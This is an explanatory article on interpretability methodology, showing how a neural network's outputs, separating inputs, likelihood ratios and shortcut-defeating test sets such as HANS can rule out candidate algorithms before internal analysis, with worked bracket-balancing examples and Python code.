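# Using a Neural Network's Outputs to Rule Out Candidate Algorithms Before Looking Inside

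## What it means to rule out an algorithm from outputs

A neural network is a program whose behaviour depends on a very large set of numbers called weights. Training adjusts the weights a little at a time until the network's outputs match a set of examples. Because nobody writes down the steps that lead from input to output, the engineers who train a network can run it on any input and see the answer without knowing what procedure produced it. Large language models, the networks behind chatbots, are the best-known example.

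Studying a network's weights is slow, and it goes better with some idea of what to look for. The network's outputs can supply part of that idea. If a procedure would get certain sums right every time, and a network keeps getting them wrong, the network is probably not running that procedure. A researcher with a list of possible procedures can rule out some of them this way before looking at the weights.

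### The function and the algorithm

A function is a pairing of inputs with outputs. *Position* (Eberle, McGee and colleagues, 2025) defines an algorithm as a finite set of rules or operations for transforming inputs into outputs. He, Achterberg and colleagues (2024) illustrate the difference with a supermarket cash register. Its function is addition, and its algorithm involves choices that the function leaves open, such as whether to hold the numbers in decimal, binary or Roman numerals. For decimals, the usual procedure adds the rightmost digits first and carries a one when they reach ten. The third level, below the algorithm, is the gears or silicon that carry it out. The three levels come from the neuroscientist David Marr.

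We don't know in advance which algorithm a network uses, even for a sum as small as 36 + 59. Anthropic's *Tracing the thoughts of a large language model* (2025) starts with two obvious possibilities for how the company's model Claude adds these numbers. It might have memorised a huge addition table, or it might use the longhand method taught in school, where 6 + 9 is 15, so you write 5 and carry 1, and then 3 + 5 + 1 is 9. When the researchers looked inside the model, they found a different method. One path through the network estimates the rough size of the answer while another computes the exact last digit, and the two combine to give 95, the number near 92 that ends in 5.

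All three procedures give 95, so the answer doesn't show which one Claude used. Asking Claude doesn't help either, because it describes carrying the one. Anthropic suggests that Claude learned to explain sums from explanations people wrote, and learned to do sums separately. A network's description of its own method is therefore just another output, and a poor guide to the algorithm it uses.

Each of the three is a candidate algorithm, meaning a procedure that the network might be using on the task, specified precisely enough to run as a program.

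### Some vocabulary

Language models read and write tokens, which are chunks of text that can be a word, part of a word, a digit or a short run of digits. The model gives every token in its vocabulary a score, called a logit, for how well it would fit next. A token's probability is proportional to *e* raised to the power of its logit, so a token whose logit is 2 higher than another's is about seven times as likely. The model then picks a token, adds it to the text and runs again on the longer text.

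A model that generates its answer from left to right must write the leading digit first, whereas a pupil doing longhand arithmetic finds the last digit first. Unless the model writes out its working beforehand, it must compute whether a carry affects the leading digit before writing that digit.

Internal analysis is the study of a network's weights and its activations, the temporary numbers it computes while processing a particular input. Researchers can read information out of the activations, or change them and watch the output. For example, Anthropic asked a model for the capital of the state that contains Dallas. When researchers replaced the model's internal representation of Texas with that of California, its answer changed from Austin to Sacramento. This is good evidence that the model was using the state as an intermediate step.

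An interchange intervention makes the same kind of change to test a specific algorithm. The researcher copies the internal state from one input into the run on another and checks whether the output changes as the algorithm predicts. *Arithmetic in the Wild* (Feucht, Haklay and colleagues, 2026) used this test to rule out rotation as the way Llama-3.1-8B answers questions like "what month is six months after August?" The model represents the months in a circle, so it could plausibly have answered by rotating six places round it. It could also have used addition: August is month 8, 8 + 6 = 14, and 14 converts to February. The researchers pasted the state from month questions into ordinary addition prompts. In over 60% of cases the model then produced the predicted sum, 14 for the August question (or, oddly, the sum plus 100), and it never produced a month. Rotation can't explain this result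 because it never computes the number 14.

*The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma*, a 2025 paper on testing causal hypotheses about neural networks, represents an algorithm as a graph with input nodes, output nodes and inner nodes for the intermediate variables. The algorithm becomes a causal hypothesis when someone claims that the inner nodes correspond to internal states of the network, so that changing one of those states has the same effect on the output as changing the corresponding variable.

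### Two routes, one of which needs a shortlist

*Everything, Everywhere, All at Once* (Méloux, Portet and colleagues, 2025) sorts methods for reverse-engineering a network into two strategies. In "where-then-what", researchers first find a circuit, a subset of neurons and connections that reproduces the behaviour by itself, and then interpret its parts. They judge the circuit by how often its output differs from the whole network's. In "what-then-where", they start with a candidate algorithm and search the activations for states that play the role of its intermediate variables. They usually score the match by interchange intervention accuracy, the share of activation swaps after which the network gives the output the algorithm predicts.

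The months result came by the second route, which can only find algorithms that someone thought to look for. For some tasks, the candidates come from textbooks. Eberle and colleagues, who studied how models navigate graphs, could start with breadth-first search, depth-first search and Dijkstra's algorithm. But most of what language models do has no textbook list of algorithms. Méloux and colleagues write that "no systematic method exists for choosing which candidate algorithms to test", and earlier researchers had proposed a few by hand.

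Since early 2025, people have begun to automate the proposing of hypotheses. Li, Tan and colleagues (2026), in *Bucketing the Good Apples*, still call the usual workflow "largely evaluative rather than constructive", but they offer a way to improve a failing hypothesis. They separate the inputs on which it passes interchange tests from those on which it fails, then look for a variable that distinguishes the two groups. On a toy logic task, repeating this recovered the whole hypothesis from one that contained only the final output. HYVE, from *Can Language Model Agents be Helpful Circuit Explainers in Mechanistic Interpretability?* (2026), is a language model agent that proposes a role for a component, tests the proposal by intervention and revises it if the test contradicts it. *Unsupervised Causal Abstractions Discovery* (2026) proves that, under certain conditions, an existing algorithm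 can learn a high-level causal model from low-level measurements without a hand-made candidate. These methods are promising, but they all need access to the system's internals, and HYVE explains individual components, whereas a candidate algorithm describes the whole procedure.

Every candidate on the shortlist takes time to test. Anthropic estimated in 2025 that understanding the circuits behind one prompt of a few dozen words took a few hours of human work. Internal tests can also pass the wrong candidate. Méloux and colleagues found incompatible algorithms with perfect scores inside a single tiny network trained on the logical function XOR. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) warns that standard tools yield plausible explanations even for networks with random weights, and recommends testing any finding against explicit alternative hypotheses. A useful shortlist therefore includes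 serious rivals and as few implausible candidates as possible. Checking candidates against the network's outputs is an easy way to produce one. As He and colleagues argue in Marr's terms, a good description of what a system does narrows the search for how it does it.

### Why a mismatch counts for more than a match

Suppose the candidate is longhand addition by a network that sometimes drops a carry. This candidate makes no mistakes on 32 + 45, which has no carry. A rival that combines a rough estimate with an exact last digit can get this sum wrong. When its estimate is off, the answer should be 67 or 87, with the last digit still right. Errors that occur only on sums with carries are a behavioural signature of the first candidate, meaning a pattern in the outputs that it predicts and at least one rival does not. If the network repeatedly misses sums like 32 + 45 by ten, the signature is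 absent and the first candidate is ruled out.

Written out, with *A* for the candidate, *H* for everything else the prediction relies on, and *S* for the signature:

- If *A* and *H* are both true, *S* will appear.
- *S* does not appear.
- So *A* is false or *H* is false.

If *H* is secure, we can rule out *A*. This is a valid inference, called modus tollens. The reverse inference ("longhand predicts errors on carries, the errors are on carries, so the network uses longhand") is the fallacy of affirming the consequent. *On Logical Inference over Brains, Behaviour, and Artificial Neural Networks* (Guest and Martin, 2023) argues that neuroscientists risk this fallacy when they infer from a network's resemblance to human data that the network works as people do. It gives the example of two mantelpiece clocks with the same face, one driven by clockwork and the other by a chip. Both show the time,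 but you can't tell from the face which mechanism is behind it.

A match is still evidence for a candidate, but its strength depends on how often rival algorithms would produce the same signature. Suppose candidate *A* produces the signature 99% of the time and its rival *B* produces it 90% of the time. Seeing the signature multiplies the odds on *A* against *B* by only 99/90, or 1.1, while failing to see it multiplies them by 1/10. If *B* would produce the signature only 1% of the time, a match multiplies the odds by 99. That is strong evidence, but only against *B*, because a third algorithm that nobody has written down might produce the same pattern.

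In *How persuasive is a good fit?* (2000), the psychologists Roberts and Pashler argued that a close fit between any theory and its data doesn't show which outcomes the theory could not have fitted, how firmly the data rule those outcomes out, or how likely other outcomes were in the first place. This matters especially for candidate algorithms because they are easy to patch. For example, a longhand algorithm that drops carries can be changed to also misread a digit occasionally, and after enough patches it can fit any error.

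In the worst case, two candidate algorithms give the same output for every input. In the toy task of Li and colleagues, a network has to find the truth value of "(*a* and *b*) or *c*", which is always the same as that of "(*a* or *c*) and (*b* or *c*)". They trained the network on input-output pairs alone, so the training data fit both formulas equally well, and correct answers could not show which one the network had learned.

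Mistakes can be more informative than correct answers. Rotation and addition both give the correct answer to every month question, but a procedure that adds first and converts afterwards needs an extra step whenever the total passes 12, while rotation treats the step from December to January like any other. Feucht and colleagues report that Llama was right on 82% of month questions with offsets of up to a year, and that most errors (across months, weekdays and hours together) came where the answer had to loop round to the start of the cycle. That pattern favours addition, and it was visible without opening the network. How strongly it does so depends on the exact share of errors that loop round, because 78 of the 144 possible month questions do so anyway, and a bare majority of the errors would not be evidence for addition.

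### What else could have gone wrong

The weak spot in elimination is *H*. The physicist Pierre Duhem argued early in the twentieth century that no hypothesis predicts anything by itself, so a failed prediction shows only that at least one of the assumptions behind it is false. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Underdetermination of Scientific Theory* gives two examples. When Uranus strayed from the orbit that Newton's mechanics predicted, astronomers kept his mechanics, dropped the assumption that there were only seven planets, and found Neptune. They tried to explain Mercury's unexpected orbit in the same way, with a planet called Vulcan, but Vulcan did not exist, and a new theory of gravity eventually explained the orbit.

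When a network's answers don't match a candidate algorithm's, the first thing to suspect is noise. A model that samples its tokens at random will sometimes give a different answer from the one its own algorithm produces, and the lapse rate is the assumed probability of this. At a lapse rate of 2%, two wrong answers in a hundred carry-free sums are no evidence against longhand addition, but twenty would be very hard to attribute to lapses.

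The network may also have interpreted the question differently or had trouble with its format. Linguists and psychologists distinguish competence, an underlying capacity, from performance, its expression on one occasion. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) applies this distinction to language models, whose performance can depend on prompt format, tokenization, context length and output limits. A model that can't reply in the format a test requires may still assign the right completion a higher probability than the wrong one, so a researcher who records only the written reply would rule out too many algorithms. *Deflating Deflationism* (2025) adds auxiliary task demands and computational limits as possible causes of failure. *Arti-"fickle" Intelligence* (2025) adds that training meant to make a model well behaved can interfere with a task it is able to do, and that small changes in wording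 can greatly affect its answer.

A subtler assumption is that the network uses one algorithm throughout. *A model of errors in transformers* (2026) describes a case where this assumption seems to have failed. The paper derives a formula for how accuracy should fall as a task gets longer. On ordinary addition, Flash and DeepSeek followed the predicted curve, but Gemini Pro did not follow it at all. The researchers suspected that Pro switches between algorithms for numbers of different lengths. To test this, they used a prompt that forced every model to split the numbers into lists of digits and work through a fixed procedure. All three models then fitted the curve. This doesn't show directly that Pro was switching before, since the new prompt changed the task in other ways too. But testing the assumption was much better than just blaming it for the poor fit.

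Repeating a question gives an estimate of the noise in the network's answers. Easy questions in the same format, which every candidate algorithm answers correctly, show whether the network is performing the task at all. If it fails those too, the test hasn't ruled out any candidates.

### Four kinds of evidence

Four kinds of output evidence can rule out candidate algorithms, and addition gives an example of each. One kind is accuracy on inputs where a suspected heuristic should fail. A heuristic works on most ordinary inputs but fails on an identifiable class, so a researcher can build a test set entirely from that class. For example, a network that only estimates sizes and matches last digits should do badly on sums chosen to make the estimate wrong. If it does well on them, that rules out the heuristic. Another kind is the pattern of wrong answers. Answering 87 for 32 + 45 is a different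 mistake from answering 78, and different procedures produce them.

Altered inputs test whether an answer changes when it should. Longhand addition still works if a sum is restated in base 9, with carrying at nine instead of ten, but a memorised decimal table does not. The last kind is the difficulty curve, which plots accuracy against the size of the problem. If longhand has an independent 1% chance of getting each digit wrong, it should get about 82% of twenty-digit sums completely right (0.99²⁰), and accuracy should fall smoothly as the numbers grow. A lookup table should be nearly perfect up to the largest sums it contains and fail beyond them.

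## Writing candidates as programs and finding inputs that separate them

All of this evidence depends on knowing exactly what each candidate algorithm would output on each input. "The network counts the brackets" is too vague, because it could mean several procedures that give different outputs. So the first step is to write every candidate as code, run it on every input in the test domain and see where the outputs differ.

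One example is the task of judging whether a string of brackets is balanced, meaning that every closing bracket matches an earlier opening one and none is left open. `(())()` is balanced. `())(()` is not, because its third bracket has no unmatched opening bracket before it. There are only 2⁶ = 64 strings of six brackets, so a laptop can check all of them in an instant.

### Filling the list

The textbook procedure reads the string from left to right and tracks the depth, adding 1 for `(` and subtracting 1 for `)`. It rejects the string if the depth ever drops below zero or ends above zero. Another correct procedure repeatedly deletes every adjacent pair `()` until nothing changes, and accepts the string if nothing remains. The two procedures are behaviourally equivalent, meaning they give the same output on every input in a stated domain, here bracket strings of any length. Yes/no answers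 can't distinguish them, so they share one entry on the list.

Partial procedures are correct procedures with a step missing or cut short. A network might track the nesting depth but never check that it ends at zero, or it might delete `()` pairs for only two rounds, which leaves `((()))` unfinished. When adding numbers, the equivalent would be a procedure that looks only one digit ahead for a carry.

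Heuristics are easy to invent for this task. One accepts any string with equal numbers of opening and closing brackets. A better one also requires the string to start with `(` and end with `)`. A much simpler one always outputs "no".

A lookup table stores the strings from training and gives a default answer to anything else. A network could easily memorise all 64 strings of six brackets, and a lookup table would then give the same answers as the correct procedure on all of them. To rule out lookup, we need strings that training can't have covered, which in practice means longer ones.

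Finally, some candidates are mixtures, such as lookup for short strings and equal counts for long ones. A mixture with a free choice of when to switch can imitate anything, so it's only worth listing if its switching condition is written down in advance.

For other tasks, the list of candidates may need less obvious entries. Eberle and colleagues add two candidates to the textbook search algorithms for navigating a graph. One is simulated annealing, which makes random changes to a solution and becomes less likely over time to accept changes that make it worse. The other is amortised inference, in which the network has compressed a frequently used search into a direct mapping from problem to answer.

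### Running the candidates

The code for three of the bracket candidates is short:

```python
from itertools import product

def running_depth(s):
    depth = 0
    for c in s:
        depth += 1 if c == "(" else -1
        if depth < 0:
            return False
    return depth == 0

def equal_counts(s):
    return s.count("(") == s.count(")")

def equal_with_ends(s):
    return equal_counts(s) and s.startswith("(") and s.endswith(")")

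domain = ["".join(p) for p in product("()", repeat=6)]
print([s for s in domain if running_depth(s) != equal_with_ends(s)])
```

The last line prints the separating inputs for one pair of candidates, meaning the inputs on which the two give different outputs. Here there is exactly one, `())(()`. The same comparison for the other candidates gives this table:

| Candidate | Strings accepted | Separating inputs against the correct rule | Accuracy on all 64 |
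|---|---|---|---|
| Running depth (correct) | 5 | 0 | 100% |
| Always "no" | 0 | 5 | 92% |
| Equal counts | 20 | 15 | 77% |
| Running depth, no final check | 20 | 15 | 77% |
| Two rounds of deletion | 4 | 1 | 98% |
| Equal counts with the right ends | 6 | 1 | 98% |

Accuracy is a poor way to tell candidates apart. The equal-counts candidate and the one without the final check both score 77%, but their outputs differ on 30 of the 64 strings. So it's worth comparing every pair of candidates, not only each candidate with the correct rule.

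If the network always follows its rule, five strings can tell the six rows apart: `((()))`, `()()()`, `())(()`, `)()()(` and `((()()`. The correct rule accepts the first two and rejects the rest, and no two candidates give the same pattern of answers.

### Candidates the network has no room to run

Researchers can rule out some candidates before running any tests. A transformer, the design behind most current language models, passes its input through a fixed stack of layers. Within a layer, each position can gather information from all earlier positions at once, but only information that the layers below have computed. The number of layers therefore limits how many sequential steps a single pass can perform, however long the input is.

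Li, Guo and Andreas (2025), in *(How) Do Language Models Track State?*, write pseudo-code for four ways a model could track a set of objects through a series of shuffles, specifying what the model would hold at each position after each layer. The obvious candidate applies one shuffle per layer, so 100 shuffles would take about 100 layers. Another combines neighbouring shuffles in pairs, then pairs of pairs, and needs only about log₂(100), or seven, layers. A 12-layer network could therefore track 100 shuffles with the pairing method but not with the step-by-step one. Even if each layer could apply two shuffles, 12 layers would handle only 24 of the 100.

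The same argument removes the left-to-right loop from the bracket list. Forty brackets need a chain of forty updates, which a two-layer transformer can't run, but it can compute the same function another way. In the first layer, each position averages +1 for every `(` and −1 for every `)` up to that point, and this average is negative exactly where the nesting depth is negative. In the second layer, the final position checks whether any average was negative and whether the last one is zero. The correct rule therefore stays on the list, even though the loop doesn't. Repeated deletion does worse than this two-layer method. If each round takes a layer, the network can only handle nesting about as deep as the number of layers, so the procedure works on only some inputs.

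Complexity theory can rule out more algorithms at once, but under more conditions. TC⁰ is the class of problems solvable by fixed-depth circuits whose gates check whether enough of their inputs are on and whose size grows only polynomially with the input length. Theorists have shown that a transformer with a fixed number of layers and limited numerical precision can't compute anything outside TC⁰ in one pass. Tracking three shuffled objects is in TC⁰, but tracking five is among the hardest problems in NC¹, a class whose circuits can grow in depth with the logarithm of the input length. If TC⁰ is smaller than NC¹, no such transformer can track five objects through arbitrarily many shuffles in one pass, so every exact algorithm for the task can be ruled out.

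Most theorists expect the two classes to differ, but this was still unproved in August 2026. The theoretical computer science titles in *OpenAI Math Collection* (2026), a catalogue of papers written by an OpenAI model, did not include a proof as of October 7. A proof would apply only to sequences of unlimited length, so it wouldn't rule out a particular 12-layer network being exactly right on every sequence of up to fifty shuffles. For a real test, the number of layers is therefore usually more useful than the complexity class.

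None of these exclusions holds for a model that writes out its working, because every token it writes gets another pass through all the layers. A model that writes down the arrangement after each of 100 shuffles can run the step-by-step algorithm with very few layers. *Protoreasoning in Tiny Transformers* (2026) reports that small models answer almost perfectly on the kind of problem they were trained on, that their accuracy collapses on other kinds, and that written traces almost always help them generalise. So before deleting a candidate on these grounds, a researcher has to check that the model answers straight away, with no hidden reasoning before the visible reply.

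### Why random tests miss good shortcuts

Suppose the remaining candidates are the correct rule and a shortcut that accepts any string that starts with `(`, ends with `)`, and has equal numbers of each. Among strings of six brackets, the two disagree only on `())(()`. A hundred random strings will miss it with probability (63/64)¹⁰⁰, or about 21%. If it turns up, a network using the shortcut may get only one answer in the hundred wrong, which would look like an occasional mistake by a network using the correct rule.

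Longer strings bring a different problem. Only about 0.6% of random strings of forty brackets are balanced, so a candidate that always answers "no" is right 99.4% of the time. A test of a hundred such strings has a 55% chance of containing no balanced string, and in that case it can't catch a candidate whose only fault is rejecting some balanced strings.

*Algorithmic Capabilities of Random Transformers* (2024) deals with this by building the data deliberately. Two thirds of its strings start out balanced. The program then swaps some brackets in half of all the strings, and independently flips some in half. Flipping a single bracket in a balanced string makes the counts unequal, so both the equal-counts rule and the correct rule reject it. Swapping keeps the counts equal, so any swap that spoils the balance produces a string that the equal-counts rule accepts and the correct rule rejects.

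A random test set drawn from the same source as the training data will also rarely reveal failures on inputs that are uncommon in that source. *Transformers Learn Shortcuts to Automata* (2022) trained models on strings of forty zeros and ones, with both symbols equally likely. Nearly all such strings contain between 14 and 26 ones. Accuracy fell sharply when the proportion of ones changed, apparently because the new strings had counts of ones that were rare in training.

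Li, Kaufmann and colleagues (2025), in *Can Interpretation Predict Behavior on Unseen Data?*, based an experiment on the difference between equal counts and correct nesting. They trained 270 small transformers, with one to three layers, to classify strings of up to forty brackets. Half of the training strings were balanced and the other half had unequal counts, so both rules classified every one correctly. All 270 models reached at least 99% accuracy on new strings of the same kind. The researchers then tested the models on 1,000 separating inputs, which were strings with equal counts but incorrect nesting.

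The models now behaved very differently. Sixty-six accepted every string, as the equal-counts rule predicts, and 61 of these had a single layer. Only three rejected every string, as the nesting rule requires, although 28 rejected at least 90%. No one-layer model learned the nesting rule. This fits the argument that one layer doesn't have enough room for it, since the two-layer method needs its first layer to work out the depths before the second can check them.

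The most useful result matched neither candidate. Eighteen one-layer models gave nearly identical answers on the separating strings, accepting a string if it opened with `(` and rejecting it if it opened with `)`. They scored about 55%, which looks like guessing, because about 55% of the strings happened to open with `)`. A researcher who looked only at the score would have ruled out both original candidates without learning what the models did instead.

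These models can't have used the first-symbol rule on ordinary strings, because it wrongly accepts half of the unbalanced ones in training. They must have used a better procedure on those strings and fallen back on the first symbol when the strings were unfamiliar. Li, Kaufmann and colleagues suspect that this fallback is left over from early training. It appeared only in models trained without weight decay, a setting that shrinks weights the network doesn't need. This possibility complicates the whole method, because separating inputs show only which procedure a network uses on those inputs. If its training data contained none, the network may use a different procedure on other inputs.

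The paper presents its results as support for the view that rule-following is all or nothing. That may be too strong, since by the paper's own measure only 53% of the models settled near equal counts or correct nesting. The first-symbol rule accounts for eighteen of the others, leaving more than a hundred that none of the three rules clearly describes.

It's also risky to drop a candidate because the training data seem to favour its rival. In *Patterning*, Wang and Murfet (2026) retrained models on the same task, using 100 models for each version of the data. With the original data, the models rejected an average of 31% of the separating strings. Adding strings that were correctly nested except for two extra closing brackets at the end cut the average to 0.4%, and all 100 models learned equal counts. Adding a different set of near misses raised it to about 50%. The added strings changed which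 rule the models learned, even though both rules give the same answer to every one of them and a researcher therefore couldn't have used them to tell which rule a model had learned.

### Searching for disagreement

Sixty-four strings are few enough to list, but most tasks have far too many inputs for that. A researcher can instead search for inputs on which the candidates disagree. Since the candidates are programs, the researcher can change an input a little at a time, keep the changes that increase the difference between two candidates' outputs, and run millions of trials before running the network at all.

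Golan, Raju and Kriegeskorte (2019), in *Controversial stimuli*, developed this idea for models of human vision. There the neural networks were the candidates and people were the system under test. For two networks *A* and *B* and two digits, say 7 and 3, the simplest version of their score for an image is

min{ *p*_A(7), *p*_B(3) },

where *p*_A(7) is the probability *A* gives to the image being a 7. The score is high only if *A* is confident of a 7 and *B* is confident of a 3. The search starts from random noise and adjusts the pixels to raise the score. If it succeeds, a person who looks at the image can't agree with both networks, so at least one of them must be wrong about that person. Nobody has to decide beforehand what the image really shows.

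Thirty people judged 720 of these images and 100 ordinary handwritten digits. The network that predicted their answers best was one that models what each digit looks like, rather than one that only learns to attach labels. On the ordinary digits alone, the label-learning networks did better. People's answers also predicted one another better than any of the nine networks did, so all nine were wrong to some degree. For some images, two label-learning networks confidently chose different digits while people saw nothing recognisable, which is evidence against both networks.

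The method also works for language. Golan, Siegelman and colleagues (2022), in *Testing the limits of natural language models for predicting human language judgments*, asked 100 English speakers which of two sentences they were more likely to come across. With random pairs of eight-word sentences from Reddit, nine language models did not differ significantly in how well they predicted the choices. With pairs selected to make two models disagree, many differences appeared. For example, GPT-2 gave a higher probability to "Where is Vernon Roche when you need him" than to "Rust is generally caused by salt and sand". ELECTRA, another model, ranked them the other way round, and all ten people who saw the pair chose the sentence about rust. GPT-2 was still among the best predictors overall, so one failure wasn't a good reason to discard it.

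When the researchers altered words to create stronger disagreements, the weakest models fell well below 50%. Those inputs were designed to expose the models' errors, so the result is of little use for estimating how often they would be wrong on ordinary sentences.

With more than two candidates, the best input is the one whose answer is expected to reduce uncertainty about them the most. Golan, Raju and Kriegeskorte considered this approach but found it too difficult for large vision networks, so they compared one pair at a time. It's easy for a dozen short programs. If the candidates are equally plausible, lapses are rare and every answer is yes or no, the best input is the one that splits the candidates' answers most evenly.

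### How much one answer is worth

Networks do lapse, so a single mismatch shouldn't eliminate a candidate outright. Let ε be the lapse rate. If a network answers *n* yes/no questions and departs from a candidate's answer on *k* of them, the probability of those answers under that candidate is

(1 − ε)ⁿ⁻ᵏ εᵏ.

This is the candidate's likelihood. We compare two candidates by dividing one likelihood by the other. The terms cancel for inputs where both predict the same answer, so these inputs leave the odds unchanged, however many there are. Each separating input multiplies the odds by (1 − ε)/ε in favour of the candidate that correctly predicted the network's answer. At a lapse rate of 5%, this factor is 0.95/0.05, or 19. Three separating inputs that favour the same candidate multiply the odds by 19³, or 6,859.

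Now suppose the network's outputs match *A* on six separating inputs and *B* on four. Four of the factors cancel, leaving a ratio of 19², or 361 to 1, in favor of *A*. But if *A* were the true algorithm, four or more lapses in ten would happen only about once in a thousand tests, so *A* is probably wrong too. The ratio only compares the two candidates, so it's important to also check how well the better one fits on its own.

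It's safer to estimate the lapse rate from similar questions on which all the candidates agree than to pick whatever rate best fits the separating inputs. Fitting it to the separating inputs can make a bad candidate's failures look like noise. With ε at 40%, four misses in ten are expected, and each separating input shifts the odds between two candidates by a factor of only 1.5.

The formula also assumes that lapses are equally likely in both directions, which can mislead in the bracket example. The correct answer is "no" for all 15 strings that separate equal counts from the correct rule, so a network that defaults to "no" on difficult strings will get all 15 right. The test also needs balanced strings such as `((()))`, for which "no" is the wrong answer.

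### Twenty items can be one piece of evidence

Multiplying the ratios is valid only if lapses are independent, and lapses on items built from one template often aren't. For example, a test might use twenty strings that have equal counts but open with `)`. The correct rule rejects them all, and the equal-counts rule accepts them all. If the network rejects all twenty, the formula gives odds of 19²⁰ to 1 against the equal-counts rule. However, a network that normally compares counts but rejects any string that opens with `)` would also reject all twenty. The first-symbol models show that networks can have such quirks.

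Suppose there's a 5% chance that a template triggers a quirk that reverses the network's answer to every item in it. If the network uses the equal-counts algorithm, the probability that it rejects all twenty strings is then at least 5%, and adding more strings from the same template can't reduce it below that. The ratio therefore can't rise above about 0.95/0.05, or 19 to 1 again. A second template that doesn't share the quirk provides more evidence than another thousand items from the first.

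Golan, Raju and Kriegeskorte addressed a related problem in comparing their vision models by recalculating the differences 100,000 times, each time with a new random sample of both the people and the images. A result that depended on a few unusual images would then show up as uncertain. For a network, the equivalent is to resample whole templates instead of individual items.

For the candidate that checks for equal counts and the right first and last brackets, there is only one separating string of six brackets. Testing the network on it twenty times mostly measures how noisy the network is on that string. There are six separating strings of eight brackets and 28 of ten, which is enough to vary where the depth first drops below zero and how far it falls, and to see whether the network's answers depend on either.

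## Building test sets on which a suspected shortcut must fail

For a language task, a researcher can produce separating inputs by writing templates for sentences that a suspected shortcut must get wrong. In *Right for the Wrong Reasons* (2019), McCoy, Pavlick and Linzen built HANS (Heuristic Analysis for NLI Systems), the best-known test set of this kind. The networks they tested are long obsolete, but the design is still worth copying.

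In natural language inference (NLI), a network reads two sentences, a premise and a hypothesis. It should answer "entailment" if the premise makes the hypothesis true, "contradiction" if the premise makes it false, and "neutral" if the premise does neither. A popular training set was MNLI, which has 392,702 labelled pairs. BERT, a transformer that Google released in 2018, got 84% of the MNLI test questions right.

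Doing the task properly means working out who did what to whom. McCoy and colleagues suspected that networks were skipping this step, and they wrote down three heuristics that the networks might be using instead:

| Heuristic | Answers "entailment" if the hypothesis is… | Where it succeeds | Where it fails |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lexical overlap | made entirely of words from the premise | The lawyer was advised by the actor → The actor advised the lawyer | The doctors visited the lawyer → The lawyer visited the doctors |
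| Subsequence | an unbroken run of words from the premise | Angry tourists helped the lawyer → Tourists helped the lawyer | The senator near the lawyer danced → The lawyer danced |
| Constituent | a complete grammatical unit of the premise, such as a clause | The lawyer knew that the judges shouted → The judges shouted | If the actor slept, the judge saw the artist → The actor slept |

The heuristics are nested. Every clause of the premise is an unbroken run of its words, and every such run consists of words from the premise. So the lexical overlap heuristic covers every pair that the other two cover, and some that they don't.

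### Why these three

A model could learn these heuristics from the MNLI training data because they usually give the right label there. In MNLI, 2,158 pairs support the lexical overlap heuristic and 261 contradict it, so the heuristic is right on 89% of the pairs it applies to. For the subsequence heuristic, 1,274 pairs support it and 72 contradict it, and for the constituent heuristic, 1,004 support it and 58 contradict it.

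Even the 261 pairs are weaker evidence against the heuristic than they look. In 133 of them, the premise contains a negation that the hypothesis lacks, as in "I don't care" and "I care". A network can learn that a missing "not" means contradiction and keep using lexical overlap for everything else. Only the other 128 pairs, about one in 3,000 in the training set, clearly count against the heuristic.

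By the same counts, full overlap occurs in only 0.6% of the training pairs, so no network could reach 84% on MNLI with these heuristics alone. Each heuristic is a candidate for what the network does when every word matches, and some other procedure has to handle the remaining pairs.

### Writing the templates

For each heuristic, McCoy and colleagues wrote five templates on which it gives the right answer and five on which it gives the wrong one. One of the templates that defeat the subsequence heuristic is

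The N₁ P the N₂ V → The N₂ V,

where N stands for a noun, P for a preposition and V for a verb. Filling in the slots gives "The lawyer by the actor ran" and "The actor ran". A program generated 1,000 pairs from each template, which makes 10,000 pairs per heuristic and 30,000 in all.

Several controls remove other explanations for a wrong answer. The lexical overlap pairs exclude hypotheses that are also subsequences or constituents of the premise, and the subsequence pairs exclude constituents. Otherwise a network could fail the lexical overlap pairs by using one of the narrower heuristics.

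Each sentence also had to make sense with its subject and object swapped, as "The doctor visited the lawyer" does. Otherwise, a network could reject "The book read the student" without looking at the premise, just because books don't read.

McCoy and colleagues also controlled for how verbs are used in the training data. "The doctor believed the lawyer saw the officer" doesn't entail "The doctor believed the lawyer", but a network could easily get this wrong if its training data only contained "believed" with a noun as its object. Such an error would come from a gap in the network's vocabulary and wouldn't be evidence of a shortcut. They therefore chose only verbs that appear at least 50 times in MNLI in each construction the template needs.

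HANS has two labels, "entailment" and "non-entailment", because the line between "neutral" and "contradiction" was often unclear for these sentences. A network trained on MNLI outputs one of three labels, so the researchers counted both "neutral" and "contradiction" as "non-entailment".

### Below chance is different from chance

They trained four networks on MNLI. DA compares the words of the two sentences without any information about their order, ESIM reads the words in sequence, and SPINN combines them according to a grammatical tree. BERT was the strongest of the four. The table shows their accuracy in per cent, with the HANS scores in the order lexical overlap, subsequence, constituent:

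| Network | MNLI | HANS, heuristic right | HANS, heuristic wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| DA | 72 | 99, 100, 97 | 1, 2, 3 |
| ESIM | 77 | 98, 100, 99 | 1, 2, 1 |
| SPINN | 67 | 96, 96, 93 | 2, 6, 11 |
| BERT | 84 | 95, 99, 98 | 16, 4, 16 |

Most of the scores in the last column are below 10%. Guessing at random between the two labels would score 50% everywhere, and picking at random among the three MNLI answers would score 67% in the last column, because two of the three count as "non-entailment".

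Scores near 50% would have shown very little. A network might score 50% by guessing, by using the heuristic half the time, or by handling half the templates correctly and failing the rest. A score of 2% is much more informative because guessing can't produce it. Something must be pushing the answers in one direction, and the heuristic predicts that direction.

Reporting the two halves separately is important because an average can hide a pattern. BERT's answers on HANS were very predictable, but its six scores average 55%, which looks like guessing.

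On HANS, a network that always answers "entailment" gives the same answers as one that uses lexical overlap, because every hypothesis in HANS consists of words from its premise. The MNLI score rules out the first candidate, since a network that gave one answer to everything would get only about a third of MNLI right. Researchers therefore need to use an ordinary test set alongside one built to defeat a shortcut.

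As with the brackets, the number of templates matters more than the number of sentences. ESIM scored 4% or less on each of the fifteen templates that contradict a heuristic.

Sentence difficulty alone doesn't seem to explain the networks' failures on HANS. McCoy and colleagues tested 95 people recruited online, who averaged 76%, and three linguists, who averaged 97%. HANS is therefore harder for ordinary readers than MNLI, on which an earlier study had measured 92%. But the online participants got 75% of the entailment pairs and 77% of the non-entailment pairs right, so difficulty lowered their accuracy about equally on both kinds, whereas the networks failed on only one.

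### The pure heuristic is too simple as well

BERT didn't use the correct rule, but its results don't fit pure lexical overlap either. It scored 0% on pairs that swap subject and object, such as "The judge called the lawyer" and "The lawyer called the judge". It scored 39% on conjunctions, such as "The actor and the doctor saw the artist" and "The actor saw the doctor". A network that relied on lexical overlap with occasional lapses should score about the same on both. With 1,000 pairs in each template, 0% and 39% are too far apart to come from a single lapse rate.

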